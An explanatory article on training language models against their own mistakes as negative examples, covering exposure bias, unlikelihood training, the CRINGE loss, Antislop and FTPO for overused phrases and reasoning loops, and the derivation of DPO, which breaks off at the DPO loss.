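# Training a language model on its own mistakes as negative examples

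## Background: what it means to train against a model's own mistakes

A language model is a neural network that computes how likely each possible continuation of a text is. A program uses it to write by choosing one continuation after another. Developers train the model mostly on text they want it to imitate, but they can also train it on text they want it to avoid. The model's own bad output, such as sums it gets wrong or phrases it repeats too often, is a ready supply of text to avoid.

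A *negative example* is an output that training makes less likely. In *How much do LLMs learn from negative examples?*, Hamdan and Yuret (2025) divide the usual training of a model into three phases: pretraining on general text, fine-tuning on good answers, and learning from human feedback. They find negative examples only in the last phase, which uses rejected answers as well as approved ones.

### Predicting the next token

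The model reads and writes *tokens*, which are words, fragments of words or single characters from a fixed vocabulary. For every position in a text the network outputs one number per vocabulary entry, the *logit* $a_i$. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that sum to 1:

$$p_i = \frac{\exp(a_i)}{\sum_j \exp(a_j)}$$

To generate text, the program picks the most probable token (greedy decoding) or draws one at random according to the probabilities (sampling), appends it to the text and runs the network again. The probability of a whole answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed from the prompt and the tokens before it.

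Pretraining adjusts the network's parameters so that the token that really came next in some document gets a higher probability. *Supervised fine-tuning* does the same with a smaller collection of prompts and good answers. In both cases the loss for an answer of $L$ tokens is

$$-\sum_{t=1}^{L} \log p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

where $y_{<t}$ stands for the tokens of the good answer before position $t$. No wrong answer appears anywhere in the formula. Wrong answers lose probability all the same, and a slip that Cen, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging the Training-Inference Gap in LLMs by Leveraging Self-Generated Tokens*, reproduce from a fine-tuned model is a good place to see how. The question concerns a painting that cost \$2,000 more than three times \$160,000. The model answered 484000. The right answer is 482000, so after "48" the model wrote the token "4" where "2" belonged.

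Suppose that at this position the model gave "2" a probability of 0.4, "4" a probability of 0.5, and a third token the remaining 0.1 (illustrative numbers). Training on the correct solution pushes the logits in the direction $x^* - p$, where $x^*$ is 1 for the true token and 0 for every other, and $p$ is the model's probability for each token. *Neural Text Degeneration with Unlikelihood Training* (Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues, 2019) uses this notation. The logit of "2" goes up by 0.6, that of "4" goes down by 0.5 and that of the third token by 0.1. If one step moved the logits by these amounts, the new probabilities would be about 0.65, 0.27 and 0.08. The wrong "4" would lose nearly half its probability, although it never appeared in the training data, because probabilities have to sum to 1.

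That calculation covers only one position in one training text. The same parameters also compute the answers to every other question, and there the indirect pressure against wrong answers turns out to be weak, which leaves a use for negative examples. Hamdan and Yuret fine-tuned Mistral-7B, an open model, on up to 6,615 school science questions with their correct answers. Accuracy on questions outside the training set rose from 60 to 66 percent. The correct answers to those questions became more probable, but the plausible wrong answers did not become much less probable. A likely reason is that training on answers such as "table salt" makes short chemical answers more probable in general, including "salt water". The experiment shows that good examples do little against plausible errors, but the wrong answers came from a multiple-choice test, so they are not necessarily errors this model would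 have made.

### Exposure bias

Training on good text also gives the model no practice at continuing after a mistake. The reference solution to the painting problem contains 482000, so a model fine-tuned on it never has to predict what should follow 484000. In this kind of training, which practitioners call *teacher forcing*, the model predicts each token from correct preceding text. In use, it predicts from whatever it has just written, including any mistakes. In the painting example, the model wrote 484000 and then gave it as the answer.

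This mismatch is called *exposure bias*. *Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks* (2015) already used the term for training a model on true words when it will later have only its own predictions. The textbook *Energy-Based Models with Applications to Speech and Language Processing* (2024) says, "The model is never exposed to its own errors during training".

The damage this could do depends on the length of the answer. If a model errs with probability $\varepsilon$ at each token while the history is correct, and never recovers after its first error, then an error at token $t$ spoils everything from $t$ to the end. The expected number of bad tokens in an answer of $L$ tokens is then roughly $\varepsilon L^2/2$, compared with $\varepsilon L$ if errors were independent. With $\varepsilon = 0.001$ and an answer of 100 tokens, that is about 5 bad tokens instead of 0.1. *Backtracking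 When It Strays* (2026) derives a bound with the same quadratic growth for a student model that trains on a teacher model's text. It is a worst-case bound, and the quadratic growth depends on the assumption that the model never recovers.

Researchers have disagreed about whether real models behave that way. *Exposure Bias versus Self-Recovery* (2019) tested the idea by switching the history. If exposure bias were severe, a model should write much better after 100 tokens of real text than after 100 of its own, and a shuffled or random history should produce a badly distorted continuation. Even after random text, the continuations kept basic language structure, which suggested that errors do not simply pile up. Arora, El Asri and colleagues (2022), in *Why Exposure Bias Matters*, came to the opposite conclusion: errors do accumulate and generation quality suffers. They also found that perplexity,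 the standard measure of how well a model predicts a given text, fails to register the accumulation. (Perplexity uses the human-written history at every step, so a model can score well on it without ever having to continue from a mistake.)

These results conflict less than they seem to. Both studies are old by the standards of the field, and the 2019 test looked at whether the text stayed well formed. A model can return to fluent English after a string of nonsense and still carry a wrong sum through to the last line. Work from 2026 still treats the problem as unsolved in tasks where early errors stay in the input to later steps. *GRAFT* (2026) studies models that plan a sequence of software tools, where one wrong tool near the start can make the rest of the plan wrong. *Retrieving from Your Own Mistakes* (2026) studies a system that looks up documents in several steps, where a wrong passage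 remains in the query for all later steps. *Distill Where the Student Goes* (2026) makes the general point that a model can get better at predicting what follows correct text without behaving better after its own text.

The obvious remedy is to have the model generate text during training. DAgger, a method from robotics and other imitation learning, runs the learner and has an expert supply the right action in each situation the learner reaches. Scheduled sampling mixes some of the model's predictions into the history but keeps the original text as the target, which can then fail to fit what the model wrote. In an example from *Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks*, the reference reads "I took a long walk" and the model has written "I took a walk", so the next target is "walk" again. Cen and colleagues avoid this by computing new targets that fit the model's text. They show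 the model the reference answer, have it predict again at each position in its own faulty text, and train on the tokens where the two versions differ. In the painting example, the new target after "48" is "2".

In all of these methods, the mistake is in the history and the target is still a good token, so the model learns what to write at or after an error. A negative example instead makes the error itself the target, and training lowers its probability. For example, the unlikelihood loss $-\log(1-p)$ grows with the probability $p$ of an unwanted token. Training can use either approach or both.

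### Which mistakes, and who decides

A model's *own mistake* is an output that it produced and that someone or something has judged wrong. Some mistakes are accidents that a second attempt would not repeat. A *characteristic mistake* is an error or unwanted habit that a given model repeats across many prompts, more often than a stated baseline such as human text. For example, Welleck and colleagues found in 2019 that when their model continued passages by greedy decoding, 43 percent of the short word sequences in its continuations were repeats, compared with 0.5 percent in human continuations. They also found that the model's top prediction for the next token had already occurred in the preceding 128 words 62 percent of the time, compared with 49 percent for the tokens people used. The baseline matters more in this second measurement because repeating words is normal in English, so only the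 excess over the human rate is the model's habit.

An example is *on-policy* if it was sampled from the current version of the model being trained. It is *off-policy* if it comes from another model, an older version of the same model, or a person. The wrong options in Hamdan and Yuret's science questions are off-policy. A model's own answer from last week is also off-policy, strictly speaking, if training has changed the model since. A habit that was common then may have nearly disappeared. On-policy examples are not necessarily better. *Multi-Turn On-Policy Distillation with Prefix Replay* (2026) reviews earlier work in which the benefit of on-policy data depended on the stage of training, and a teacher model's guidance became unreliable once the student had written all of the preceding text.

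The *labeller* is whatever decides that an output is a mistake. Five kinds are common, and an example shows how differently they judge. Four friends share a dinner that cost \$84, want to add a 20 percent tip, and ask a model for a short message saying what each owes. The correct amount is \$25.20. The model's message opens with "I hope this message finds you well", gives each share as \$26.20, and thanks everyone for coming to a birthday party that never took place.

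- A person can object to anything they notice. The stiff greeting is easy to notice, and so is the birthday for someone who was at the dinner. The wrong sum gets through unless the reader works it out.
- An answer checker, or *verifier*, is a program that compares the figure with a known result. It rejects \$26.20 every time. It would accept the same message with \$25.20 in it, birthday party included.
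- A comparison with human text works on counts over many messages. If the greeting opens 30 of the model's messages in 100 and one in 100 of those that people write, it is a habit of the model. A wrong number looks like any other number to this method.
- A judge model is a second language model with written instructions for grading. It can apply a rule such as "mention nothing the user did not supply" to thousands of messages, which no simple program can do. It also makes a language model's errors, possibly the same ones as the model it grades.
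- The model itself can grade its own output, and this works best when the grading gives it something the writing did not. In the painting example, the model that had written 484000 changed the digit once the reference answer stood in its prompt. Without that help, a model that miscalculates a tip may well miscalculate it again when checking.

Training does not penalise *unseen mistakes*, which are errors that the labeller misses or that the model happens not to make during training.

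### Reward, the reference model and pass@k

In reinforcement learning, the model writes answers and each answer receives a *reward*, a number that rates how good it is. The reward can be as simple as 1 for a correct result and 0 for an incorrect one, or it can come from a separate reward model that imitates human preferences. Direct preference optimization (DPO) omits the reward model and trains on pairs of a better and a worse answer.

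Training of this kind can carry a model a long way from where it began. To limit that, developers keep a *reference model*, a frozen copy of the model from before training, and add a *KL penalty* for moving away from it. The penalty is a multiple of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of

$$\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

over answers $y$ that the current model $\pi$ writes. It is zero while the two models agree, and large when the trained model favours answers that the frozen copy finds improbable.

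*Pass@k* is the share of problems for which at least one of $k$ sampled answers is correct. A model with a 10 percent chance of success per attempt on every problem scores 10 percent on pass@1 and about 65 percent on pass@10. At small $k$ the measure reflects how reliable the model is, and at large $k$ it shows whether the model can produce a correct answer at all.

### Winston's arches and Collins's tagger

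The idea that a well-chosen wrong example can teach more than another right one predates neural language models. Winston (1970), in *Learning structural descriptions from examples*, a doctoral thesis at MIT, described a program that learned concepts such as "arch" from scenes of toy blocks. After a first arch, a teacher showed it two uprights that touched each other under the top block and told it that this was not an arch. The program compared the descriptions, found that the uprights touched only in the second, and added a rule that they must not touch. From another non-arch, in which nothing held up the top block, it learned that the top block must be supported. Winston called such an example a *near miss*. Because a near miss differs from a true arch in very little, ideally in one respect, the program can identify which difference disqualifies it.

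McLure, Friedman and Forbus (2015) observe in *Extending Analogical Generalization with Near-Misses* that a person had to choose and label each near miss, and had to understand how the program represented its concepts internally. The near misses were therefore not the program's own mistakes. Their system found near misses automatically by searching its labelled examples for pairs that looked alike but had different labels. On 60 map regions in six categories, such as bays and straits, its best accuracy was 77 percent, compared with 62 percent without near misses.

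The learner's own errors became the teaching material in the structured perceptron of 2002, which Collins, in *Discriminative Training Methods for Hidden Markov Models*, applied to labelling words with their parts of speech. The program tags a training sentence with its current parameters and compares the result with the correct tags. If they agree, nothing changes. If they differ, the parameters $\alpha$ move towards the correct tagging $y$ and away from the program's own tagging $z$:

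$$\alpha \leftarrow \alpha + \Phi(x, y) - \Phi(x, z)$$

Here $\Phi$ counts features of the tagged sentence. Collins's example is "the man saw the dog", in which the program has wrongly tagged "saw" as a noun. The update adds 1 to the parameter for "saw" as a verb and to the parameters for the three tag sequences that occur only in the correct version. It subtracts 1 from the parameters for the four corresponding features of the wrong version. In today's terms, the negative example is on-policy and the labeller is an answer key. The method made 11.9 percent fewer errors on parts of speech and 5.1 percent fewer on finding noun phrases than a tagger trained to maximize likelihood.

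Collins also proved that if some setting of the parameters separates every correct tagging from every wrong one by a margin $\delta$, the program makes at most $R^2/\delta^2$ mistakes in training, where $R$ limits how far the feature counts of a right and a wrong tagging can differ. This bound does not depend on the number of possible wrong taggings, which grows exponentially with the length of the sentence. It is therefore enough to use the wrong taggings the program actually produces as negative examples.

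The proof depends on the score being a weighted sum of features, so its guarantee does not extend to neural networks. Welleck and colleagues still group their penalty for repeated words with Collins's method. Unlike his method, theirs uses a softmax, so any probability that training takes from one token goes to the other tokens in the vocabulary.

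## Penalising words and phrases a model overuses

Repetition is convenient to train against because a program can detect it by comparing a text with itself. In 2019, Welleck and colleagues introduced *unlikelihood training* to reduce repetition by adding a penalty on unwanted tokens to ordinary training. Later methods kept the penalty but found the unwanted tokens in other ways. Some used labelled sentences or a classifier, and one from 2025 uses counts to find what a particular model writes more often than people do.

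### Unlikelihood training

At each position $t$ of a human text, the token-level version takes the ordinary loss for the true next token $x_t$ and adds a term for a set $C_t$ of unwanted tokens:

$$-\log p(x_t \mid x_{<t}) \;-\; \alpha \sum_{c \in C_t} \log\bigl(1 - p(c \mid x_{<t})\bigr)$$

The constant $\alpha$ sets the weight of the penalty. A token with probability 0.5 adds 0.69 to the sum, and one with probability 0.01 adds 0.01.

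Welleck and colleagues put into $C_t$ every word that had already occurred in the passage, except the word that came next. In the text "the dog chased the cat", the unwanted words when the model predicts "cat" are "the", "dog" and "chased". When it predicts the second "the", that word is not on the list, because repeating it is correct there. Nobody has to label the unwanted words by hand. The list also tends to contain the most common English words, which the model overused as well.

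In this version the model never generates text during training, so the negative examples are only words it might have repeated. The sequence-level version uses the model's actual output. The model reads 50 tokens of human text and continues greedily for 100 more. A program marks each token that belongs to a word sequence found earlier in the continuation, and training applies $-\log(1-p)$ to the marked tokens. About half of the updates in this stage use this method, and the rest continue the earlier training on human text.

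The test model was trained on about 100 million words of Wikipedia. On test passages, the token-level penalty cut the share of repeated four-word sequences in its greedy continuations from 44 to 28 percent. The sequence-level penalty alone cut it to 14 percent, and both penalties together cut it to 6 percent. With beam search, which tracks several candidate continuations and keeps the most probable, the combination cut repeats from 52 percent to 1.3 percent. Perplexity rose only from 25.6 to 26.7. Crowdworkers who compared pairs of continuations preferred the combined method to the baseline 82 percent of the time. They preferred the token-level penalty to the baseline 57 percent of the time, which could be due to chance.

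The penalty on the model's own continuations did more in 1,500 updates than the penalty on human text did over a full training run of up to 150,000. The advantage may come from using on-policy negative examples, but the two versions also pick their tokens by different rules, which could account for some of it. Welleck and colleagues also tried penalising randomly chosen tokens of the continuation, whether or not they repeated anything, and this worked too, though less well. It may have worked because a random token from such repetitive text is often part of a repeat anyway.

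This kind of penalty needs a list of bad tokens, but some faults are properties of the whole text. *Implicit Unlikelihood Training* (Lagutin, Gavrilov and Kalaidin, 2021) therefore added a reward for the whole continuation, equal to 1 minus its share of repeated four-word sequences. On a small GPT-2 model, this cut repetition under greedy decoding from 5.6 percent with unlikelihood training alone to under 1 percent. With sampling from the most probable 90 percent of the distribution, repetition was about 0.7 percent for both methods, so the extra reward mattered mostly for greedy decoding.

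### Contradictions and common words

Contradictions, unlike repeated words, are not visible in the text itself, so training against them needs labels. In *Don't Say That! Making Inconsistent Dialogue Unlikely with Unlikelihood Training*, Li, Roller and colleagues (2019) took these labels from an existing dataset of sentence pairs. The labels were based on crowdworkers' annotations of what each sentence stated. They trained a chatbot normally on the compatible pairs and applied the unlikelihood loss to every token of the second sentence in about 110,000 contradictory pairs.

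Before this training, the model gave contradictions a perplexity of 12.5 and neutral replies 36.7, so it treated contradictions as much more probable. Li and colleagues attribute this to shared vocabulary. For example, most of the words in "I love running" also appear in the statement it contradicts, "I do not like running". The model gave a neutral reply a higher probability than a contradiction in only 18 percent of cases before training and in 78 percent afterwards. With a full conversation as context, the improvement was smaller, from 37 to 70 percent. Training raised the perplexity of contradictions to 248.9, while perplexity on ordinary dialogue rose only from 11.4 to 11.9.

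These contradictions were off-policy, since people had written them. The test also compared ready-made sentences, so it did not measure how often the chatbot contradicts itself in its own replies.

The same work contains a penalty that is closer to a model's own habits. During training, a program keeps a running count of the tokens the chatbot writes and scales the penalty on each token $c$ by

$$\beta(c) = p_{\text{model}}(c)\,\log\frac{p_{\text{model}}(c)}{p_{\text{human}}(c)}$$

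where the two probabilities are the token's overall frequencies in the model's output and in human text. The penalty applies only while the model uses the token more often than people do, and it reaches zero when the rates match. The commonest words, which make up 40 percent of human usage, made up 49 percent of the chatbot's. The strongest penalty brought them to 39.9 percent, but perplexity rose from 11.4 to 14.4. Most of the freed probability went to moderately common words, and the rarest words stayed at 7 percent of output, compared with 10 percent in human text.

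### The CRINGE loss

Unlikelihood training lowers the probability of a bad token without naming a replacement. The CRINGE loss, which Adolphs, Gao and colleagues (2022), in *The Cringe Loss*, introduced, supplies one. For each token of a bad answer, the program takes the model's $k$ most probable alternatives, draws one of them at random according to their probabilities, and compares its logit $s^+$ with the logit $s^-$ of the bad token:

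$$\log\bigl(1 + \exp(s^- - s^+)\bigr)$$

In the painting example from the previous section, the model gave the wrong digit "4" a probability of 0.5, the right digit "2" 0.4 and a third token 0.1. The method would pick "2" as the alternative four times in five, with a loss of $\log(1 + 0.5/0.4) \approx 0.81$. One time in five it would pick the third token, and training would then favour another wrong answer. The method therefore depends on the model already being fairly good, as Adolphs and colleagues acknowledge.

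The whole process also repeats. After training on labelled good and bad answers, the model answers the training prompts again. A classifier labels the new answers, the program adds them to the dataset, and training starts over. Each round therefore adds mistakes from a recent version of the model, including any that the previous round caused.

In one experiment, a chatbot replied to toxic comments. The classifier judged 59 percent of its replies safe at baseline, 87 percent after unlikelihood training, 94.5 percent after one round of CRINGE and 99.9 percent after repeated rounds. In a second experiment, on avoiding contradictions, the corresponding figures were 79, 92, 95.3 and 96.5 percent. In a third, which used thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback on general conversation, repeating CRINGE did not improve the average score, and scores fell slightly on unfamiliar topics.

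The 99.9 percent is less impressive than it looks because the same classifier labelled the training answers and scored the test. Results from a separate toxicity checker confirmed that the method worked well, but both tools measured only toxicity. All three sample replies that Adolphs and colleagues print from the trained chatbot begin with "I'm sorry", and one continues, "Do you have any pets? I have a cat." Three replies are too few to prove that the training created a new verbal habit, but a toxicity classifier would not have detected one.

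### Antislop's profile of a model's habits

Writers and researchers use *slop* to mean the kind of generic, low-quality text that language models produce. In *Antislop*, Paech, Roush and colleagues (2025) use it more narrowly for words and phrases that a model repeats far more often than people do. Their method starts by identifying these words and phrases for a given model.

The model writes 2,000 pieces in response to creative writing prompts from Reddit. A program counts the words and the two- and three-word sequences in them, leaving out function words such as "above" and "a". For each pattern $p$ it computes

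$$\rho(p) = \frac{f_{\text{LLM}}(p)}{f_{\text{human}}(p)}$$

which is the pattern's frequency in the model's output divided by its frequency in human text. For Gemma-3-12B, an open model from Google, the name "Elara" had a ratio of 85,513. The phrase that reduces to "heart hammered ribs" had a ratio of 1,192, and "voice trembling slightly" 731. A ratio this high says as much about how rare the pattern is in human writing as about how often the model writes it, but the absolute counts can be striking too. Across 96 prompts, one Mistral model wrote "eyes never leaving" 102 times.

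Most models overuse many of the same words and phrases. In profiles of 67 models, "flickered" was among the 120 most overused words for 98.5 percent of them, and "voice barely whisper" was among the 40 most overused three-word sequences for 69 percent. The profiles differ more between model families than within them, so Paech and colleagues build one for each model. They did not test how much worse a profile built for a different model would work.

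The human baseline is weaker for single words than for phrases. The phrase baseline consists of Reddit stories and old books from Project Gutenberg, so fiction is compared with fiction, but the single-word baseline is a general word-frequency list. Most models' lists include "nodded", "muttered" and "whispered", which would probably be on a human novelist's list too. About three-quarters of the lists include "containment" and "addendum", perhaps because of what some of the prompts asked for.

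### From the profile to training pairs

Forbidding a phrase's first token is a simple way to keep a model from writing the phrase, but it also blocks other words. If the vocabulary splits "catatonic" into "cat" and "atonic", a ban on "cat" removes every other word that starts with that token. With 8,000 patterns banned this way, Gemma's writing score fell from 68 to 28 out of 100.

The Antislop sampler lets the model finish writing a banned phrase, then goes back to the phrase's first token and multiplies that token's probability by $10^{-10s}$, where $s$ is a strength between 0 and 1. It then discards every token whose probability is too small a fraction of the top token's, and draws again. A banned word can therefore still appear when nothing else fits. Suppose a user requests an essay on tapestry weaving, and after "The art of" the model gives "Tapestry" a probability of 0.99 and "Mural"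 0.0005. With $s = 0.2$, "Tapestry" drops to 0.0099. "Mural" is still only about a twentieth as probable, which is below the cutoff of a tenth, so the sampler discards it and the model writes "Tapestry" again.

The sampler removed all the banned patterns in the main test without harming the writing. But it slows generation, because each return to an earlier token wastes work. Throughput fell by 69 percent with 1,000 banned patterns and by 96 percent with 8,000.

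Paech and colleagues therefore use the sampler to produce training data. Each time the sampler goes back to replace a banned phrase, it yields one example, which consists of the text so far, the rejected token and several chosen ones. For the text "Once upon a time, Princess", the rejected token is "Elara", and the chosen tokens might be "Madelyne", "Nadia", "Freya" and "Isolde". The labeller here is a comparison with human text, and the negative example comes from the model about to be trained. The better answers also come from that model, as in CRINGE. The sampler has already replaced any banned phrases earlier in the text, so the text resembles what the model will be continuing after training.

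A rejected token need not be bad in itself. If the model writes "heart hammered against his ribs", the rejected token is the one that begins "heart", an ordinary word that is undesirable only at that point in that story. The program also removes some examples of the most overused phrases, since a few phrases would otherwise supply most of the examples.

### Final token preference optimization

The training method, *Final Token Preference Optimization* (FTPO), changes the model's prediction at the single position where the banned phrase began. It has to make other tokens more likely than the one that was most likely before training. This takes a large change in the logits, which can easily damage the model. The loss has three parts.

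The first part pushes the chosen tokens above the rejected one. If $a_c$ is the logit of a chosen token, $a_r$ that of the rejected token and $\Delta_c = a_c - a_r$, then

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{pref}} = \frac{\sum_c w_c \log\bigl(1 + e^{\,m - \Delta_c}\bigr)}{\sum_c w_c}, \qquad w_c = \text{clamp}\!\left(\frac{m - \Delta_c}{m},\, 0,\, 1\right)$$

Without the margin $m$ and the weights $w_c$, each term would be the CRINGE loss. The clamp keeps the weight between 0 and 1. With the default margin of 2, a chosen token that trails the rejected one has full weight, and one that leads by 1 has half weight. A chosen token that leads by 2 is about 7.4 times as probable as the rejected one and has zero weight.

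The second part limits how far the chosen and rejected logits may move from their values $a_j^{\text{ref}}$ in the reference model. For the set $T$ of these tokens,

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{target}} = \frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{j \in T} \max\bigl(|a_j - a_j^{\text{ref}}| - \tau,\, 0\bigr)^2$$

so movements smaller than $\tau$ cost nothing. The third part holds the rest of the vocabulary, $N$, in place without any free range:

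$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{nontarget}} = \frac{1}{|N|}\sum_{j \in N} (a_j - a_j^{\text{ref}})^2$$

The total loss is $\mathcal{L}_{\text{pref}} + \lambda_{\text{target}}\mathcal{L}_{\text{target}} + \lambda_{\text{nontarget}}\mathcal{L}_{\text{nontarget}}$, where the two $\lambda$ constants set the strength of the penalties. The penalties apply to logits because probabilities must sum to 1, so holding all the other probabilities fixed while two or three tokens change a lot would put pressure on tokens unrelated to the phrase.

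Removing parts of the loss showed that the safeguards matter. With the default settings, training on 10,000 examples lowered the rejected token's logit by 3.9 on average, raised those of the chosen tokens by 1.2 and moved the others by only 0.3. It suppressed 85 percent of banned patterns and left the writing score at 68. When Paech and colleagues raised the margin from 2 to 16, training kept pushing chosen tokens that already scored above the rejected one. Suppression rose to 98 percent, but the writing score fell to 20 and the output degenerated into repeated single words.

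### Results on three models

The main comparison is between FTPO and DPO (described in the next section), each used to train Gemma-3-12B on the same examples. Suppression is the drop in how often the banned patterns occur. In the long-form test, the model writes a story of about 30,000 tokens over many turns. The writing score covers shorter pieces. Lexical diversity measures the variety of words, with the original model set to 100.

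| Gemma-3-12B | Patterns banned | Suppression | Long-form score | Writing score | Lexical diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | – | 51.3 | 67.8 | 100 |
| FTPO | 2,000 | 92% | 47.5 | 68.9 | 101 |
| FTPO | 4,000 | 90% | 49.4 | 67.3 | 98 |
| FTPO | 8,000 | 83% | 52.3 | 67.5 | 95 |
| DPO | 2,000 | 82% | 36.6 | 63.0 | 91 |
| DPO | 4,000 | 81% | 34.8 | 58.2 | 82 |
| DPO | 8,000 | 81% | 26.9 | 54.6 | 74 |

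With 8,000 banned patterns, DPO suppressed almost as many as FTPO, but its long-form score fell to about half the original, while FTPO's ended slightly above it. FTPO's gain is probably noise, as other differences of a few points are likely to be. FTPO scored below the original model with the two shorter lists, and there is no obvious reason why banning more phrases should make long stories better. DPO's losses of 15 to 24 points are probably too large to be noise.

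DPO might have done better with other settings. In a separate test with 1,000 banned patterns, Paech and colleagues used a setting that holds DPO closer to the reference model. The loss of quality shrank to under 1 percent, and suppression was 75 percent, compared with 94 percent for FTPO. DPO also learned from only one chosen token per example, while FTPO learned from several.

Two other models were trained against lists of 1,000 patterns. Mistral-Small reached 89 percent suppression, and its writing scores rose slightly. Llama-3.3-70B reached only 66 percent. It tended to become repetitive under this kind of training, so Paech and colleagues restricted the changes to its final layer, which turns the network's internal state into logits.

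A model could also score well on suppression by becoming unable to write the phrases at all. To check for this, Paech and colleagues asked for short stories containing a banned phrase exactly three times. With $s = 0.4$, the sampler suppressed 90 percent of banned patterns in ordinary stories and none when the prompt requested them. Models trained with FTPO also wrote the phrases when asked to, while suppressing them elsewhere.

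Suppression is measured by counting, but other language models assign the quality scores. Claude Sonnet 4 graded the long stories and GPT-5 the shorter pieces. GPT-5's instructions list spelling, formatting, coherence, consistency, repetition and overall quality, so a stable score suggests that FTPO did not break the writing, but it is poor evidence of whether readers would enjoy the stories more. Paech and colleagues recommend repeating the quality tests with human raters.

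### Loops in reasoning models

In July 2026, Liquid AI's *Reducing Doom Loops with Final Token Preference Optimization* applied FTPO to repetition, the problem that unlikelihood training began with. It used the method on small models that reason at length before answering and sometimes repeat the same passage until they reach their length limit. This use needs no human baseline. A program looks for a passage that repeats at least four times, takes the first token of the first repeat as the rejected token, and finds up to 20 alternatives among the model's other likely predictions.

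On hard mathematics and coding prompts, the share of answers containing loops fell from 10.2 to 1.4 percent in an early version of the company's LFM2.5-2.6B, and from 22.9 to 1 percent in Qwen3.5-4B. Test scores rose although the training contained nothing new about mathematics or code, because the models now reached answers that loops had previously prevented.

The tokens that started the loops were mostly harmless in themselves. "The" was the most common, and "So", "Alternatively" and "Wait" were also frequent. "Wait" can introduce a useful check, and suppressing it too strongly made the reasoning worse, so Liquid AI limited how often any one token appeared among the examples. Training for too long often created new loops, and even well-judged training could expose other tokens that started loops elsewhere. Because training changes which mistakes a model makes, the company found it useful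 to generate new examples and train again.

### Whether overuse is a mistake

An endless loop is always a failure, but overuse of a word is harder to judge because each use may be fine. Juzek and Ward (2025) found in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models* that some people even like the overused words. They compared two versions of Llama 3.2-3B, from before and after training on instructions and human preferences. Both versions continued the first halves of 9,853 medical abstracts from 2020. The later version used "nuanced" 51 times per million words, compared with 0.6 times for the earlier one. It used 814 words significantly more often than the earlier version, and 813 of them also appeared more often than in the real second halves of the abstracts. Those second halves are a fairer baseline than a general word list because people wrote them about the same subjects in the same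 genre.

Juzek and Ward then had the later version write many abstracts from the same notes, and paired abstracts containing many of the overused words with abstracts containing few. The raters came from countries in Africa and Southeast Asia, where companies often recruit people for this work. They preferred the abstract with more of the overused words in 52.4 percent of 4,039 comparisons. The preference is small but unlikely to be chance, and preference training could amplify it. The frequency count therefore labels words as mistakes that the people whose judgements train the model prefer slightly more often than not. Both judgements can be right, because a rater who sees one abstract cannot tell that the same model has put "nuanced" into thousands of others.

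Readers also object to much more than vocabulary. Shaib, Chakrabarty and colleagues (2025) collected definitions of slop from 19 experts for *Measuring AI "Slop" in Text*. Nine mentioned irrelevant content, seven factual errors and seven repetition, but only one mentioned needlessly complex words. Three professional editors then marked up news articles and short answers. They often highlighted the same passages, but agreed on which texts were slop overall hardly more often than chance. Reasoning models also failed to identify slop reliably, which is another reason to be cautious about using AI to judge style. A frequency profile gives consistent results, but measures only a small part of what these readers disliked.

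Whether a model overuses a phrase also depends on the kind of text. Boggia (2026), in *Artificial Epanorthosis*, used a detector to count the construction "not X, but Y" in texts by three Claude models and by people. In speeches, the models used it 33.5 times per 10,000 words and people 14.9 times. In informal answers to questions, the models used it 1.3 times and people 8.2 times. The samples were small, and neither difference would be statistically significant after correcting for testing seven genres. An Italian version of the detector also produced many more false alarms on human text than on model text. If the English version did the same, the human rates are too high, which may partly explain the gap in informal answers. Still, a penalty based on the speeches could easily make the informal answers less like human ones. Paech and colleagues likewise note that their profiles, built from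 fiction, would not suit professional writing.

Boggia concludes that training should aim for the human rate in each genre rather than zero. The frequency penalty of Li and colleagues has a similar target, though not one for each genre, because it switches off once the model uses a word as often as people do. FTPO stops pushing when the alternatives win by the margin, whatever the resulting frequency, and its best suppression score is 100 percent. If it cut every pattern by 90 percent, "heart hammered ribs" would still be about 119 times as common in Gemma's stories as in human ones. But "it's not X, it's Y", which Paech and colleagues found at 6.3 times the human rate in some models, would fall below the human rate, to about 0.6 times.

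## Ranking a model's own answer below a better one

Penalizing words or phrases works when the fault is in a specific part of the text, but many faults aren't. An answer can be evasive throughout, or correct in every sentence and still not what the user wanted. Preference learning therefore compares whole answers. Each training example consists of a prompt $x$, a chosen answer $y_w$ and a rejected answer $y_l$ (for "winner" and "loser"), and the labeller only has to decide which answer is better. If a model writes two good answers, the slightly weaker one still becomes a negative example.

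### The DPO loss

Until 2023, developers usually trained a reward model on such pairs, then used reinforcement learning to raise the language model's scores on it. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) showed that a single loss function can replace both steps. In the paper's standard procedure, a fine-tuned model writes two answers to every prompt and people mark the better one. Training then starts from this model, so the rejected answers are its own, and a frozen copy serves as the reference model.

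The derivation starts from the Bradley–Terry model, in which each answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ has a hidden reward $r(x,y)$. A person picks $y_1$ over $y_2$ with probability $\sigma(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2))$, where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) traces models of this kind back to research on how people tell sensations apart and choose between forms of transport.

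Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty of strength $\beta$ has a known best solution. Leaving the prompt $x$ out of the notation, since it stays the same throughout, the solution is

$$\pi(y) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z}$$

The constant $Z$ is a sum over every possible answer, which is far too expensive to compute for text. Rafailov and colleagues rearranged the equation to express the reward through the model:

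$$r(y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} + \beta \log Z$$

The Bradley–Terry formula uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so $Z$ cancels. What remains is a prediction of people's choices that depends only on the two models' probabilities. The DPO loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gives to the choice people actually made:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l)}\right)$$

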